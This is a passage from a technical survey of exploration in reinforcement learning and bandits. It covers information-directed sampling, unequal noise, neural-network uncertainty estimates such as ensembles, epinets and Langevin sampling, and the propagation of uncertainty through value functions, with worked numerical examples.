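Ghosh and colleagues propose sampling d + 1 actions first, testing whether a linear function fits their rewards, and then choosing between a linear algorithm and ordinary UCB. The test works if most actions deviate from the linear model, but it can easily miss a single exception. So needing only d measurements instead of 1/ε^d depends on knowledge about the task that the agent cannot check with few measurements. Guarantees in newer settings depend on the same condition. For example, the guarantee in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that the difference in reward between two responses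 is linear in the language model's features.

### Unequal noise

Counts treat every play as equally informative. Suppose two arms have reward noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. After four plays each, the posterior standard deviation of the mean reward is 0.05 for the quiet arm and 0.45 for the noisy one. The noisy arm would need 400 plays to reach 0.05.

An agent that knows the noise levels can correct for this by weighting each observation by the inverse of its noise variance. Kirschner and Krause (2018) show in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* that UCB and Thompson sampling can still ignore how informative an action is. Their example adds a noisier copy of every action to an ordinary bandit, with the same expected reward. The agent knows that the two copies share a mean, so it has the same estimate and the same uncertainty for both, and neither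 algorithm favors the quieter copy. But if the noise standard deviations are 0.1 and 1, one play of the quieter copy reduces the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the mean from 1 to about 0.1, while the noisier copy needs a hundred plays to do the same.

A posterior deviation measures how uncertain the agent is about an action, which can differ from how much it would learn from the next play. When the noise is the same for every action, the agent learns more from actions with larger deviations. Li and colleagues give the reduction in the entropy of the weights after one play as ½ ln(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which increases with the deviation. With a noise variance of ρ², the reduction becomes ½ ln(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ/ρ²), so if ρ² differs between actions, the most uncertain action may not be the most informative.

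### Novelty with no bearing on the best action

An agent can also learn things that make no difference to what it should do. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games whose observations include a step counter. NovelD, an agent that gives a bonus only to observations that are new in the current episode, failed completely because the counter made every observation new. Counting only the agent's positions solved one of two tasks, and counting only the game's text messages solved the other. Henaff and colleagues instead used an elliptical bonus on features that help identify the agent's own actions, as in the early remedy for noisy televisions. These features tend to leave out details like the counter, but the agent still learns the features without using the reward.

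Better estimates of uncertainty do not remove this problem if the agent is uncertain about something that doesn't affect which action is best. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives the example of a shop that can show a customer any selection of n products. The customer picks her favourite from the selection, and the shop's reward is 1 if that product is her first choice of all n, ½ if it is her second, ⅓ if it is her third, and so on. Showing every product is always best, so the shop doesn't need to learn her preferences.

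Now suppose the shop's algorithm maximises the reward plus λ times the information gained about the customer's full ranking. It first shows everything and learns her favourite. It then leaves out the favourite to learn her second choice, leaves out both to learn her third, and continues until the information is no longer worth the lost reward. With 100 products and λ = 0.2, it shows nine inferior selections and loses a total reward of about 7.1. The uncertainty about her ranking is all epistemic, and the algorithm measures it correctly. Thompson sampling would lose nothing, because the full selection is best under every ranking it could draw.

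### Three rules for one estimate

Two agents with the same posterior can still explore differently. Neither UCB nor Thompson sampling will choose an action the agent knows is inferior, even if the result would be very informative.

*Information-directed sampling* (IDS), which Russo and Van Roy introduced, can choose such an action. For each way π of distributing probability over the actions, the agent calculates Δ(π), the expected regret of the next play, and g(π), the expected reduction in entropy of its belief about which action is best. It then picks the π that minimises the *information ratio*

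Δ(π)² / g(π)

The information ratio is the squared regret the agent incurs per bit of useful information. Information about the customer's second choice is not useful, because it does not change the agent's belief about the best selection.

One of Russo and Van Roy's examples can be set in an arcade. One of eight machines always pays one token and the others never pay. A ninth machine pays 1/(2k) tokens, where k is the number of the winning machine, so it never pays more than half a token but a single play reveals the winner. Playing one of the eight has an expected regret of 0.875 and yields 0.54 bits, so the ratio of squared regret to information is 1.41. Playing the ninth has an expected regret of 0.83 and yields 3 bits, for a ratio of 0.23. IDS plays the ninth machine once and then the winner. UCB and Thompson sampling try the eight machines one at a time until they find the winner, for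 an expected regret of 3.5. With a thousand machines, their expected regret would be about 500, and IDS's would stay below 1.

Such perfectly revealing actions are rare, but the rules also differ in the two-feature example. Suppose the 99 plays gave an average reward of 0.5 and the agent must now choose among the three untried actions. The upper bound below is the estimate plus two deviations. The ratio is a simplified version from Kirschner and Krause, in which the regret is the highest upper bound of any action minus the action's own lower bound, and the information is ln(1 + deviation²/noise²). The last column gives the ratio if the noise on (0, 1) has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.

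| Features | Estimated reward | Deviation | Upper bound | Thompson sampling's chance of playing it | Ratio with equal noise | Ratio if (0, 1) is noisier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 292 | 292 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.61 | 0.27 | 25 | 25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 23 | 72 |

With equal noise, UCB and minimizing the ratio both select (0, 1), while Thompson sampling most often plays the safe action (1, 0). If (0, 1) is noisier, minimizing the ratio selects (0.8, 0.6), which also provides information about the second weight. The choices of UCB and Thompson sampling don't change, because the noise of a future play doesn't affect the current posterior.

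The full version of IDS often randomises between two actions, and Russo and Van Roy show why it has to. Suppose one machine is known to pay half the time and another pays either three quarters or one quarter of the time. If a deterministic rule that depends only on current beliefs picks the known machine once, it will pick that machine forever, because the result gives no new information and the beliefs stay the same.

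In Russo and Van Roy's simulations, IDS had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling even on ordinary bandits, where those rules already work well. However, the information gain can take a lot of computation, especially with many actions.

Kirschner and Krause's experiment comes closer to separating the effect of an agent's estimates from the effect of its rule for choosing actions. They ran 500 trials on random linear problems with three features and 30 actions. When all actions were equally noisy, a version of IDS designed to gain information about the action UCB would choose had almost the same regret as UCB. When noise levels varied between 0.1 and 1, it had lower regret than UCB, even when UCB used the same noise-weighted estimates. In that last comparison both agents had equally good estimates, so the gain came from the rule. Both also knew the exact noise levels, which an agent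 would normally have to learn.

Another version of IDS, which sought information about the whole reward function, explored too much when the noise was equal. Kirschner and Krause suspect that it was giving up reward to gain information that didn't help identify the best action.

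## Estimating epistemic uncertainty with neural networks

The formula for a linear agent's uncertainty, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), requires fixed features. A neural network learns its features, so they change during training, and computing its exact posterior is impractical, so researchers use approximations. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026) describes a persistent tension between well-founded methods that need a lot of computation and methods that need little but give estimates that are harder to interpret.

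### Why one network is not enough

A *deep Q-network* (DQN) takes a state as input and outputs one estimated Q-value for each action. The estimate doesn't show how much data supports it, so a value of 0.5 may be based on a thousand plays or none.

A network that outputs probabilities has the same problem. It makes only marginal predictions, which are the same for machines A and B in the arcade, so multiplying them gives the same joint prediction for both.

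Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that a model with nearly perfect joint predictions always leads to nearly optimal decisions, but that in some problems a model with nearly perfect marginal predictions leads to decisions no better than random guessing.

One popular remedy that takes little compute is *dropout*, which switches off random units of the network so that each pass gives a slightly different prediction. The variation between predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. But in their paper on randomised prior functions, Osband and colleagues prove that this variation stays the same if we train on many copies of the data instead of one. With a fixed dropout rate, an agent that has seen 400 wins in 1,000 plays is as uncertain as one that has seen 4 wins in 10.

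### Ensembles

A more direct approach is to train several networks. In a *deep ensemble*, each network starts from different random weights and trains on the same data. Their predictions converge where there is data, but elsewhere they still depend partly on the initial weights. The agent can use the variance of the predictions as a bonus, or it can act on one member at a time. *Bootstrapped DQN* approximates Thompson sampling by picking a random member before each episode and following that member's greedy policy until the episode ends.

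Bootstrapped DQN can also train its members on different data. In Osband and colleagues' version, each experience has a 50% chance of being included in each member's training set. If 4 of 10 plays on a machine have won, averages computed from such random subsets have a standard deviation of about 0.19. After 400 wins in 1,000 plays, the standard deviation is about 0.016. The members' disagreement therefore shrinks with more data, as the spread of a posterior would.

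However, resampling can't make ensemble members disagree about rewards the agent has never seen. If no episode of DeepSea has reached the treasure, no resampled data set contains it either. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, points out that the members' value estimates then tend to align even in states the agent has not visited. If all members predict zero for those states, the agent has no reason to visit them.

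An ensemble of K networks also needs about K times the memory and computation, which usually limits it to ten members or fewer. Sharing data among the members can hurt their individual performance. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) found that individual members of Bootstrapped DQN did clearly worse than an ordinary single agent across 55 Atari games. Each member has to learn mostly from actions that other members chose, which is harder than learning from its own. In some games, most of the ensemble's benefit came from letting the members vote on each action, which has little to do with exploration.

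### Randomised prior functions

Training can erase the differences between the members' starting weights. A randomised prior function adds a difference that training can't erase. Each member's prediction is the sum of two networks:

prediction = f(x) + p(x)

The network p has random weights that never change. Only f learns, and it learns whatever correction makes the sum fit the data.

For a toy regression, suppose that the only observation is a value of 1 at x = 0. Suppose also that a correction learned at x = 0 carries over by half to x = 1 and not at all to x = 3. An ensemble of three members might then look like this, with the three numbers in each cell referring to x = 0, 1 and 3:

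| Member | Fixed prior p | Trained part f | Prediction f + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6, 0.5, −0.8 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 1.0, 0.7, −0.8 |
| Second | −0.4, 0.2, 0.9 | 1.4, 0.7, 0 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Third | 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 |

At x = 0 the trained part cancels the prior, and all members predict 1. Their predictions differ by up to 0.6 at x = 1 and by up to 1.7 at x = 3, where only the prior matters. Without priors, and with starting outputs near zero, every member would predict 1 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 3, so the ensemble would show no uncertainty. In a task where the agent has found no reward yet, the priors make it likely that some member will overestimate the value of an unvisited state and lead the agent to it.

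Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure gives exact posterior samples for linear models with normally distributed noise. We can check this on an arm whose unknown mean has a prior variance of 1 and whose rewards have a noise variance of 1. Each member draws a prior value p, adds fresh noise to each of the n observed rewards, and chooses the correction f that minimises

Σ(noisy reward − p − f)² + f²

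The resulting prediction is p + f = (p + sum of the noisy rewards)/(n + 1). The numerator is a sum of n + 1 independent random terms, each with variance 1, so the prediction's variance is (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1), the same as the posterior variance of the mean.

Deep networks have no such guarantee. Osband and colleagues tested three ensembles of 20 members on N × N DeepSea grids with N up to 60. One had no priors, another penalised weights for moving away from their random starting values, and the third had added prior functions. All three did much better than epsilon-greedy, but only the third solved the large grids, and the time it took grew roughly as N³. A likely reason is that a network has far more weights than outputs, so keeping the weights near random values may do little to keep the members' Q-values different.

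The scale of the priors is a free choice. A prior that is too small for the task's rewards won't motivate the agent to visit anything, while a large one can keep it exploring much longer than necessary.

Vashishtha's method fills the empty regions with invented data instead. Before each episode, the agent draws invented experiences from a distribution the designer chose, gives random weights to these and to the real experiences, and trains a single network on the mixture. After n real experiences, the invented ones make up, on average, α/(α + n) of the total weight. With α = 2, this falls to 2% after 98 real experiences. Without invented data, the method becomes a form of bootstrap and can't represent a reward absent from the real data.

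With them, it solved DeepSea for N up to 50, and its learning time grew roughly as N^1.45. But the invented experiences can include knowledge of the task, such as the likely size of rewards, so this growth rate is hard to compare with that of an agent whose priors are random networks.

### Epistemic neural networks and the epinet

An *epistemic neural network* (ENN) takes an input x and a random *epistemic index* z, and outputs f(x, z). If the output for x changes with z, that variation represents uncertainty that more data could resolve. To predict several outcomes jointly, we draw one z, multiply the probabilities the network gives the outcomes for that z, and average the product over many draws.

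For machine B, a suitable network would output a winning probability of 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Half of the draws of z then predict two wins and the other half predict none, so the joint probability of two wins is 0.5. For machine A, the network would output 0.5 for every z, so the joint probability would be 0.25.

An ensemble is an ENN in which z is the number of a member. Osband and colleagues designed a cheaper one, the *epinet*, which adds a small network to an ordinary one:

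f(x, z) = μ(x) + σᴸ(φ(x), z) + σᴾ(φ(x), z)

Here μ is the ordinary network, or *base network*, and φ(x) is a set of its internal activations, such as its last hidden layer. The index z is a list of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, 30 of them in the largest test. Training updates the small network σᴸ but not the other small network, σᴾ, which is a randomised prior function.

Before training, σᴸ is close to zero, so the variation with z comes from the prior. During training, σᴸ learns to cancel this variation at the data points for every likely z, as the members did in the toy regression. The epinet treats φ(x) as a fixed input, so its training does not change the base network's activations. An agent can compute the base network's output once and then run only the small networks for each new z.

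Although the training loss covers only one outcome at a time, the epinet makes good joint predictions because σᴸ can't cancel the prior where there are no data. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that the epinet's predictions approach the exact posterior as the number of entries in z grows.

Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 100 copies of an image classifier as an ensemble, and separately added an epinet to an already trained classifier. The epinet hardly changed the classifier's marginal predictions, but its joint predictions were much better than the ensemble's, and it used fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's members. The ensemble had no prior functions, but on smaller artificial problems the epinet kept its advantage over ensembles with prior functions.

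When f is a Q-network, the agent draws one z before each episode and acts greedily on f(x, z) until the episode ends. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* reports that such agents also matched large ensembles in decision tasks. Osband and colleagues describe the prior network's design and scale as essential for good performance, and both still have to be tuned.

### A posterior over all the weights

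Training an ensemble of networks gives several plausible sets of weights. A *Laplace approximation* uses only one trained network. It treats the posterior over the weights as a normal distribution centred on the trained values, with a spread based on an estimate of how far the weights could move before they no longer fit the data.

Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, apply this idea to all the weights of a Q-network. The covariance of their distribution is the inverse of the *Fisher information matrix*, divided by the number of observations n. The matrix measures how sensitive the likelihood of the data is to each weight and each pair of weights. For a million weights it would have a trillion entries, so in their agent they keep only the diagonal, a single number Fᵢ for each weight θᵢ. This is a running average of squared gradients.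 Before each episode, the agent draws new weights

θᵢ + zᵢ / √(nω(Fᵢ + ε))

where zᵢ is a standard normal draw, ω sets the amount of exploration, and ε keeps the result finite when Fᵢ is zero.

In the two-feature example from the linear bandit, 99 plays of the action (1, 0) with unit noise give F = 1 for the first weight and F = 0 for the second. With ω = 1 and ε = 0.01, the standard deviations of the two weights are 0.10 and 1.00, as in the exact posterior.

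The diagonal formula can badly underestimate uncertainty when features occur together. Suppose the agent had instead played the action (0.71, 0.71) all 99 times. It would then know the sum of the two weights well but nothing about their difference. The expected reward of the action (0.71, −0.71) depends only on that difference, so its exact posterior standard deviation is still 1.00. The diagonal formula gives 0.14 because it treats both weights as well known. An agent that relies on this formula may never try the action.

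Even so, this approximation worked well in Schmitt and colleagues' tests. After 100 episodes of random actions on a 30 × 30 DeepSea grid, the estimated uncertainty was highest for unvisited states and generally fell as visits increased. On a standard set of 468 small tasks, their agent explored about as well as a 20-member ensemble with prior functions. It used a twentieth of the parameters and needed one extra gradient computation per update.

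But performance dropped sharply with ReLU units, the most common kind, which output zero for any negative input. The gradient is also zero for these inputs, so Fᵢ doesn't reflect the weights that feed into the unit. Schmitt and colleagues suspect this caused the drop, and used a "leaky" version with a small slope for negative inputs. Switching to leaky units made no difference to an ordinary DQN.

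Some methods save computation by applying an exact linear posterior to the last layer only. Vashishtha objects that this leaves out uncertainty about the features, and found that such an agent did not solve DeepSea.

### Samplers

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* samples from the posterior without assuming that it is normal. It uses a long random walk through the possible weights, designed so that the share of time spent in each region approaches that region's posterior probability. The weights at the end of a long enough walk are a posterior sample.

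The *Langevin* version needs only a small change to ordinary training. At each update, it takes a step of size η down the gradient of the loss L and adds noise:

w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2η/β) × standard normal noise

Under suitable conditions and with small steps, the weights settle into a distribution proportional to e^(−βL(w)), which is the posterior if β = 1 and L is the negative log of the posterior probability. For the arm played n times, the loss gets steeper as n grows. The steeper loss pulls the weight back more strongly against the same noise, so the weight's variance settles near 1/(n + 1).

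Langevin sampling can require many updates. *Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan et al., 2023) uses Langevin updates to sample Q-functions. For linear models, its proof requires 2κ ln(4HKd) updates for each of the H steps in an episode, where K is the number of episodes and d is the number of features. The *condition number* κ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix Λ divided by its smallest. In the example with 99 plays of (1, 0), these eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so κ is 100. With 10 steps per episode and 1,000 episodes, the proof requires about 2,300 updates per step in every episode. The number is high because the agent knows one direction much better than the other, which is common during exploration.

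Deep networks add to the problem because their loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. For these networks, Ishfaq and colleagues add the noise to Adam, a common training method that adapts the step size for each weight.

Other samplers can also require a lot of computation on small tasks. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) ran 2,000 iterations of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in every episode of a DeepSea task with only 15 states. Sequential Monte Carlo updates a population of samples as data arrive. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) used this method with 20 samples for grids up to depth 15 and 100 samples for grids up to depth 40, where the largest grid has 820 states.

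An agent may not need exact samples, though. *Langevin DQN* (2020) shows that a single network can achieve deep exploration with a fixed number of noisy updates per episode. An ensemble of such networks explored better than Bootstrapped DQN.

### Ensemble uncertainty from a single model

Several recent methods are designed to calculate the variance of an ensemble without training one, using a theory of very wide networks. As the layers get wider, each weight has to change less during training. In the infinite-width limit, the network behaves like a linear model whose fixed features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. The *neural tangent kernel* Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of these gradients for two inputs. It measures how strongly training on one input changes the prediction for the other.

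If the members of an infinite ensemble also have suitable prior functions, the variance of their predictions at x is

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

where X stands for all the training inputs. In the toy regression, Θ is 1 for any input with itself, 0.5 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 0 between x = 0 and x = 3. The variance is then 0 at x = 0, 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 at x = 1, and 1 at x = 3.

Like the linear agent's deviation, this variance does not respond to surprising rewards. The features of real networks also change during training, which the theory leaves out.

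The matrix Θ(X, X) has a row and a column for every training example, so inverting it is impractical for large data sets. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart et al., 2025) avoids the inversion by using the fact that the second term is itself the prediction of a trained network. To get the variance at a query point x, we can label every training input with its kernel similarity to x, train a network on these labels, and subtract its prediction at x from Θ(x, x). For a query at x = 1, the only training input, x = 0, gets the label 0.5. The trained network predicts half of that label at x = 1, so the variance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, as before.

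To avoid training a new network for every query, they train one network on many queries at once, with the query point as a second input. This is approximate, since the network has to generalise to new queries. They also save computation by calculating the similarities from the last layer's gradients alone.

They first tested whether the method gives higher uncertainty to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, using four sets of small pictures of digits, letters and clothes. It ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one 96.6% of the time, compared with 94.0% for an ensemble of 15 and 94.4% for RND. They then used the estimate as an exploration bonus in VizDoom, a 3D maze with a reward only at the goal. It was the only method tested that found the goal in all ten runs on all three versions of the task. RND came closest. The better estimates may explain this, but the agents also differed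 in how they used them. Bootstrapped DQN, for example, follows one ensemble member at a time and has no bonus.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory to prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half of RND's squared error is equal, on average, to the variance of a deep ensemble. With a specially constructed target network, RND's errors can serve as samples from a Bayesian posterior. An ordinary deep ensemble without prior functions does not give an exact posterior, even when its networks are infinitely wide.

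RND's error still concerns only the current input. In the arcade, it would be low for the door after the agent has walked through it often, even if the agent has never played the machine behind it. *Universal value-function uncertainties* (UVU), from Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, change the training so that the error also reflects what comes later. As in RND, there is a fixed random network g and a trained network u. But u doesn't learn to copy g directly. It learns a Q-function for an artificial reward

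r = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and the action the policy takes there. This reward is chosen so that g is its exact Q-function. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u can recover g and the error disappears.

Suppose that g is 0.3 for the door and 0.8 for the unplayed machine, and that u starts at −0.2 for the machine. With γ = 0.9, the artificial reward for walking through the door is 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.42. After training, u for the door is −0.42 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.60, which is 0.90 below the correct value of 0.3. This error is the machine's error of 1.00, discounted by one step. Once the agent has played the machine, u learns the machine's value of 0.8 and the door's value rises to −0.42 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.30, which removes both errors.

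For infinitely wide networks, half of the squared error again equals the average variance of an ensemble of Q-functions. Zanger and colleagues tested UVU on a task where an agent must walk to a door of a given colour. The agents learned from recordings of a policy that was expert in most situations but always failed in some, such as when the door was on the north wall. Before each attempt, an agent could reject some of the colours, so it did better if it recognised which tasks its data did not cover.

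On the largest grid, UVU had an average return of 6.72, against 6.53 for an ensemble of 35 with prior functions and 4.64 for an ensemble of three. Ordinary RND got 2.25, less than the 3.39 for rejecting colours at random. A version of RND with an added prior mechanism got 5.64. This is good evidence that UVU can replace a large ensemble for judging a given policy. But the experiment does not test exploration, because the agents could not collect data.

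The table compares the methods. K is the number of ensemble members, and "joint predictions" means that the method can draw whole functions, as Thompson sampling requires.

| Method | What it stores | Cost relative to one network | Joint predictions | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, with or without resampled data | K trained networks | About K times | Yes | Members can agree where there are no data |
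| Ensemble with prior functions | K trained and K fixed networks | Somewhat more than K times | Yes | Depends on the scale of the priors |
| Invented data (Vashishtha) | One network, plus real and invented data | One network, retrained on a new mixture each episode | Yes | Depends on the choice of invented data |
| Epinet | One network and two small ones | Less than twice the parameters on ImageNet | Yes | Depends on the design and scale of the prior network |
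| Epistemic value estimation | One network and one extra number per weight | One extra gradient computation per update | Yes | Diagonal version ignores links between weights; poor results with ReLU units |
| Langevin sampling | One network | Similar per update, but may need many more updates | Yes, one sample at a time | Slow when some directions are much better known than others |
| Contextual similarity distillation | One additional trained network | One additional network to train | No, only a variance | Has to generalise to new queries |
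| Universal value-function uncertainties | One additional trained network and one fixed one | One additional network to train | No, only a variance | Exact only for infinitely wide networks; needs a given policy |

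## Carrying uncertainty across time steps and through search trees

Wahab (2023), in *Value Bonuses Using Ensemble Errors For Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the bonus has to cover uncertainty about the states the agent may reach later, because the agent maximises the sum of future rewards. If the bonus covers only the current step, it gives the agent in the arcade no reason to go back through a door it knows well, even if the agent has never played the machine in the second room.

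### The uncertainty Bellman equation

A *Bellman equation* defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derive a similar equation for uncertainty. Each state and action has a *local uncertainty* ν, a variance that reflects what the agent does not know about the reward and the next state at that step. The uncertainty about the Q-value, which is also a variance, is

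u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² × (average u of the next state and action)

The average covers the next states the agent expects and the actions its policy takes there. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

Suppose the agent knows where the door leads, and its belief about the unplayed machine has a variance of 1. The door's local uncertainty is 0, so its u is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, or a standard deviation of 0.9. After 99 plays have reduced the machine's variance to 0.01, the door's standard deviation falls to 0.09.

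The equation assumes a given policy. If the second room also had a familiar machine and the policy always chose that one, the uncertainty about the unplayed machine would never propagate back to the door. Evaluating a policy that seeks out uncertainty therefore helps exploration.

O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is never smaller than the posterior variance of the Q-value, assuming bounded rewards and an agent that cannot return to a state within an episode. For a table of states with standard priors, they show that the local uncertainty is at most a constant divided by the visit count n. The equation can therefore use the same counts as MBIE-EB, the count-bonus algorithm described earlier, but it combines them differently over time.

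They compute the local uncertainty by applying the elliptical formula φᵀΛ⁻¹φ to the network's last hidden layer, and train an extra output of the Q-network to predict u. The method slowed their DQN by only about 10%, but training an output on its own predictions can be unstable.

### Adding variances or adding deviations

MBIE-EB adds to each reward a bonus proportional to a standard deviation, and the Q-function sums these deviations along the path. If the errors at different steps are independent, they partly cancel, so the sum overstates the uncertainty.

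Suppose a path has 25 steps without discounting, and the agent's estimate of each reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances add, so the error in the estimated total reward has a variance of 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding the standard deviations instead would give 25 × 0.1 = 2.5, which is five times too large.

An agent that adds deviations therefore treats the path as five times as uncertain as it is. If each deviation of 0.1 comes from 100 visits, it takes 2,500 visits to bring the summed bonus down to 0.5. The agent may make these extra visits to a long path it already has good reason to reject. Dividing all bonuses by five would correct this path, but it would also cut the bonus for a decision that depends on a single step from 0.1 to 0.02, so the agent might give up on a good action too early.

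O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this on a choice between one reward and a chain of ten smaller ones. They set the noise so that both options had the same total uncertainty after equal numbers of tries. The single reward had a mean of 1, and the whole chain had a mean of 0. Over 500 runs, the agent that added variances quickly learned that the single reward was better. The agent that added standard deviations took much longer and had much higher regret, even with a tuned bonus. However, the agents also differed in how they used uncertainty to explore, since the first used Thompson sampling and the second used an upper bound that included a growing logarithm.

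The same problem affects the comparison on 57 Atari games. The agent with the uncertainty equation had a median score of 95% of human performance, against 77% for an agent that added the square root of the same local uncertainty to each reward. But the second agent still used epsilon-greedy.

Adding variances can understate the total uncertainty, because errors are often correlated. If the 25 rewards all depend on one unknown quantity, the agent may be wrong about all of them by the same amount, in which case the correct standard deviation is 2.5. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of errors raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.92. In a neural network, many states share features, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

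### Removing the randomness from the bound

The equation can also overstate uncertainty when the agent's moves have random results. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example, whose numbers we can reproduce with a two-stage gamble. The first stage succeeds with a probability of 0.6 or 0.7 and the second with a probability of 0.4 or 0.5, and the agent considers the two values for each stage equally likely. Succeeding in both stages pays 100 tokens. The expected payout is 24, 28, 30 or 35 tokens, and the variance of these four values is 15.7.

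A tightened version of the equation, from 2020, gives 21.3, which is about 36% too high. It multiplies the second stage's own variance, 25, by 0.65, the average probability of reaching that stage. But the expected payout is proportional to this probability, so the variance is proportional to its square, which averages 0.425.

Luis and colleagues correct the local uncertainty by subtracting the part that comes from randomness in the outcomes. The corrected value can be negative, and is −0.6 for the first stage here. The correction is zero if both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

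They then compared three estimates of the variance in the same rule, which chooses the policy with the highest average Q-value plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The first estimate came from the corrected equation, the second from the 2020 version, and the third was the variance among Q-functions computed from sampled models of the environment. The corrected equation gave the lowest regret both on DeepSea and in a grid of seven rooms where 5% of moves went in the wrong direction.

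This is a fairly direct test of the estimate, but the result in the seven rooms may not be due to accuracy. The variance among sampled Q-functions estimates the same quantity, so in theory neither equation should give a much smaller value than it does. Both gave smaller values in the seven rooms, perhaps because the agent could return to the same place within an episode, which the theory rules out. Some of the improvement over the sampled variance may therefore have come from the agent exploring less.

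### Optimism before the first visit

Reward bonuses also raise an action's value only after the agent has tried it. RND, for example, adds a bonus to the rewards in the agent's stored experience, and the Q-network learns from these. An untried action does not appear in this experience, so the Q-network cannot learn that its result might earn a large bonus. A tabular method avoids this delay by giving every action with a count of zero a high value from the start.

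Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call the missing property *first-visit optimism*. Their method, VBE, calculates a bonus for the Q-value directly, so it can do this for untried actions too. Each member of its ensemble is a pair of networks like the one in universal value-function uncertainties, a fixed random g and a trained u, whose error also reflects later steps. The agent chooses the action with the highest

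Q(s, a) + c × (largest |u(s, a) − g(s, a)| in the ensemble)

where c sets the size of the bonus. In the earlier arcade example, the error was 1.00 for the unplayed machine and 0.90 for the door leading to it. Both actions would therefore get a bonus before the agent had ever played the machine.

VBE takes the largest error because a single network might start close to its target by chance. If the initial errors follow a standard normal distribution, one network's error has a 38% chance of being within 0.5 of zero, but eight independent networks have only a 0.05% chance of all having errors that small. Wahab and colleagues prove that, with a large enough c, an action's initial value exceeds any chosen level with high probability. The proof covers only untrained networks, and training on familiar states can also reduce the errors for unfamiliar ones.

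VBE trains only one ensemble member at each step, so it needs about twice the computation of an ordinary DQN, regardless of ensemble size. The agent uses the bonus to choose actions but does not add it to the rewards from which it learns its Q-values.

Wahab and colleagues trained another version in which each u learned to copy g, to test the effect of having the errors carry information about later steps. This version had first-visit optimism, but its bonus concerned only the current state and action. On a 50 × 50 DeepSea grid without any rewards, VBE visited all 1,275 reachable cells, while the copying version did not. RND, which carries bonuses back from later steps but lacks first-visit optimism, visited fewer cells than either.

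The delay probably explains only part of RND's poor result. In another experiment with linear models, Wahab and colleagues changed the policy that the agents assumed when learning to predict future bonuses. RND failed when this policy ignored the bonuses, but did better than VBE when the policy took them into account. This fits the example of the two machines in the second room, where uncertainty reaches the door only if the policy would choose the unplayed machine.

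### One sample for a whole episode

Thompson sampling needs more than a variance for each action. Suppose a reward lies ten steps away, and at each step one action leads onwards and the other ends the episode. The agent has not found the reward yet, so both actions have the same average value. If the agent draws new random values at every step, it picks the right action half the time and reaches the reward in one episode in 1,024. Larger variances do not help, because they make both actions' draws more variable.

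O'Donoghue and colleagues' agent draws new noise at every step in this way. *Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) proves that such an agent completes a given sequence of L actions with probability at most 2^(−L), however well it carries variances back from later steps. The proof assumes that the actions in each state have the same average value and that their values are drawn independently from symmetric distributions.

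Bootstrapped DQN avoids this by following one ensemble member for a whole episode. If a member overestimates the value of a distant state, it also tends to overestimate the actions that lead there, so the agent keeps heading in the same direction. Switching members halfway could make the agent turn back before it had learned anything.

Keeping one sample is not enough, though. Janz and colleagues' proof also applies if the agent draws all its Q-values before the episode but draws each independently. The values in a sample must be consistent with each other, so if the agent draws a payout rate of 0.8 for the machine in the second room, the door must have a value of 0.72 in the same sample.

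Janz and colleagues achieve this with a method called Successor Uncertainties. As in the linear bandit, the expected reward is φᵀw, where w is a list of unknown weights. For each action, the agent learns ψ, the discounted sum of the features it expects to encounter afterward, so the Q-value is ψᵀw. The agent draws one w before each episode, which changes the values of all the actions along a path together.

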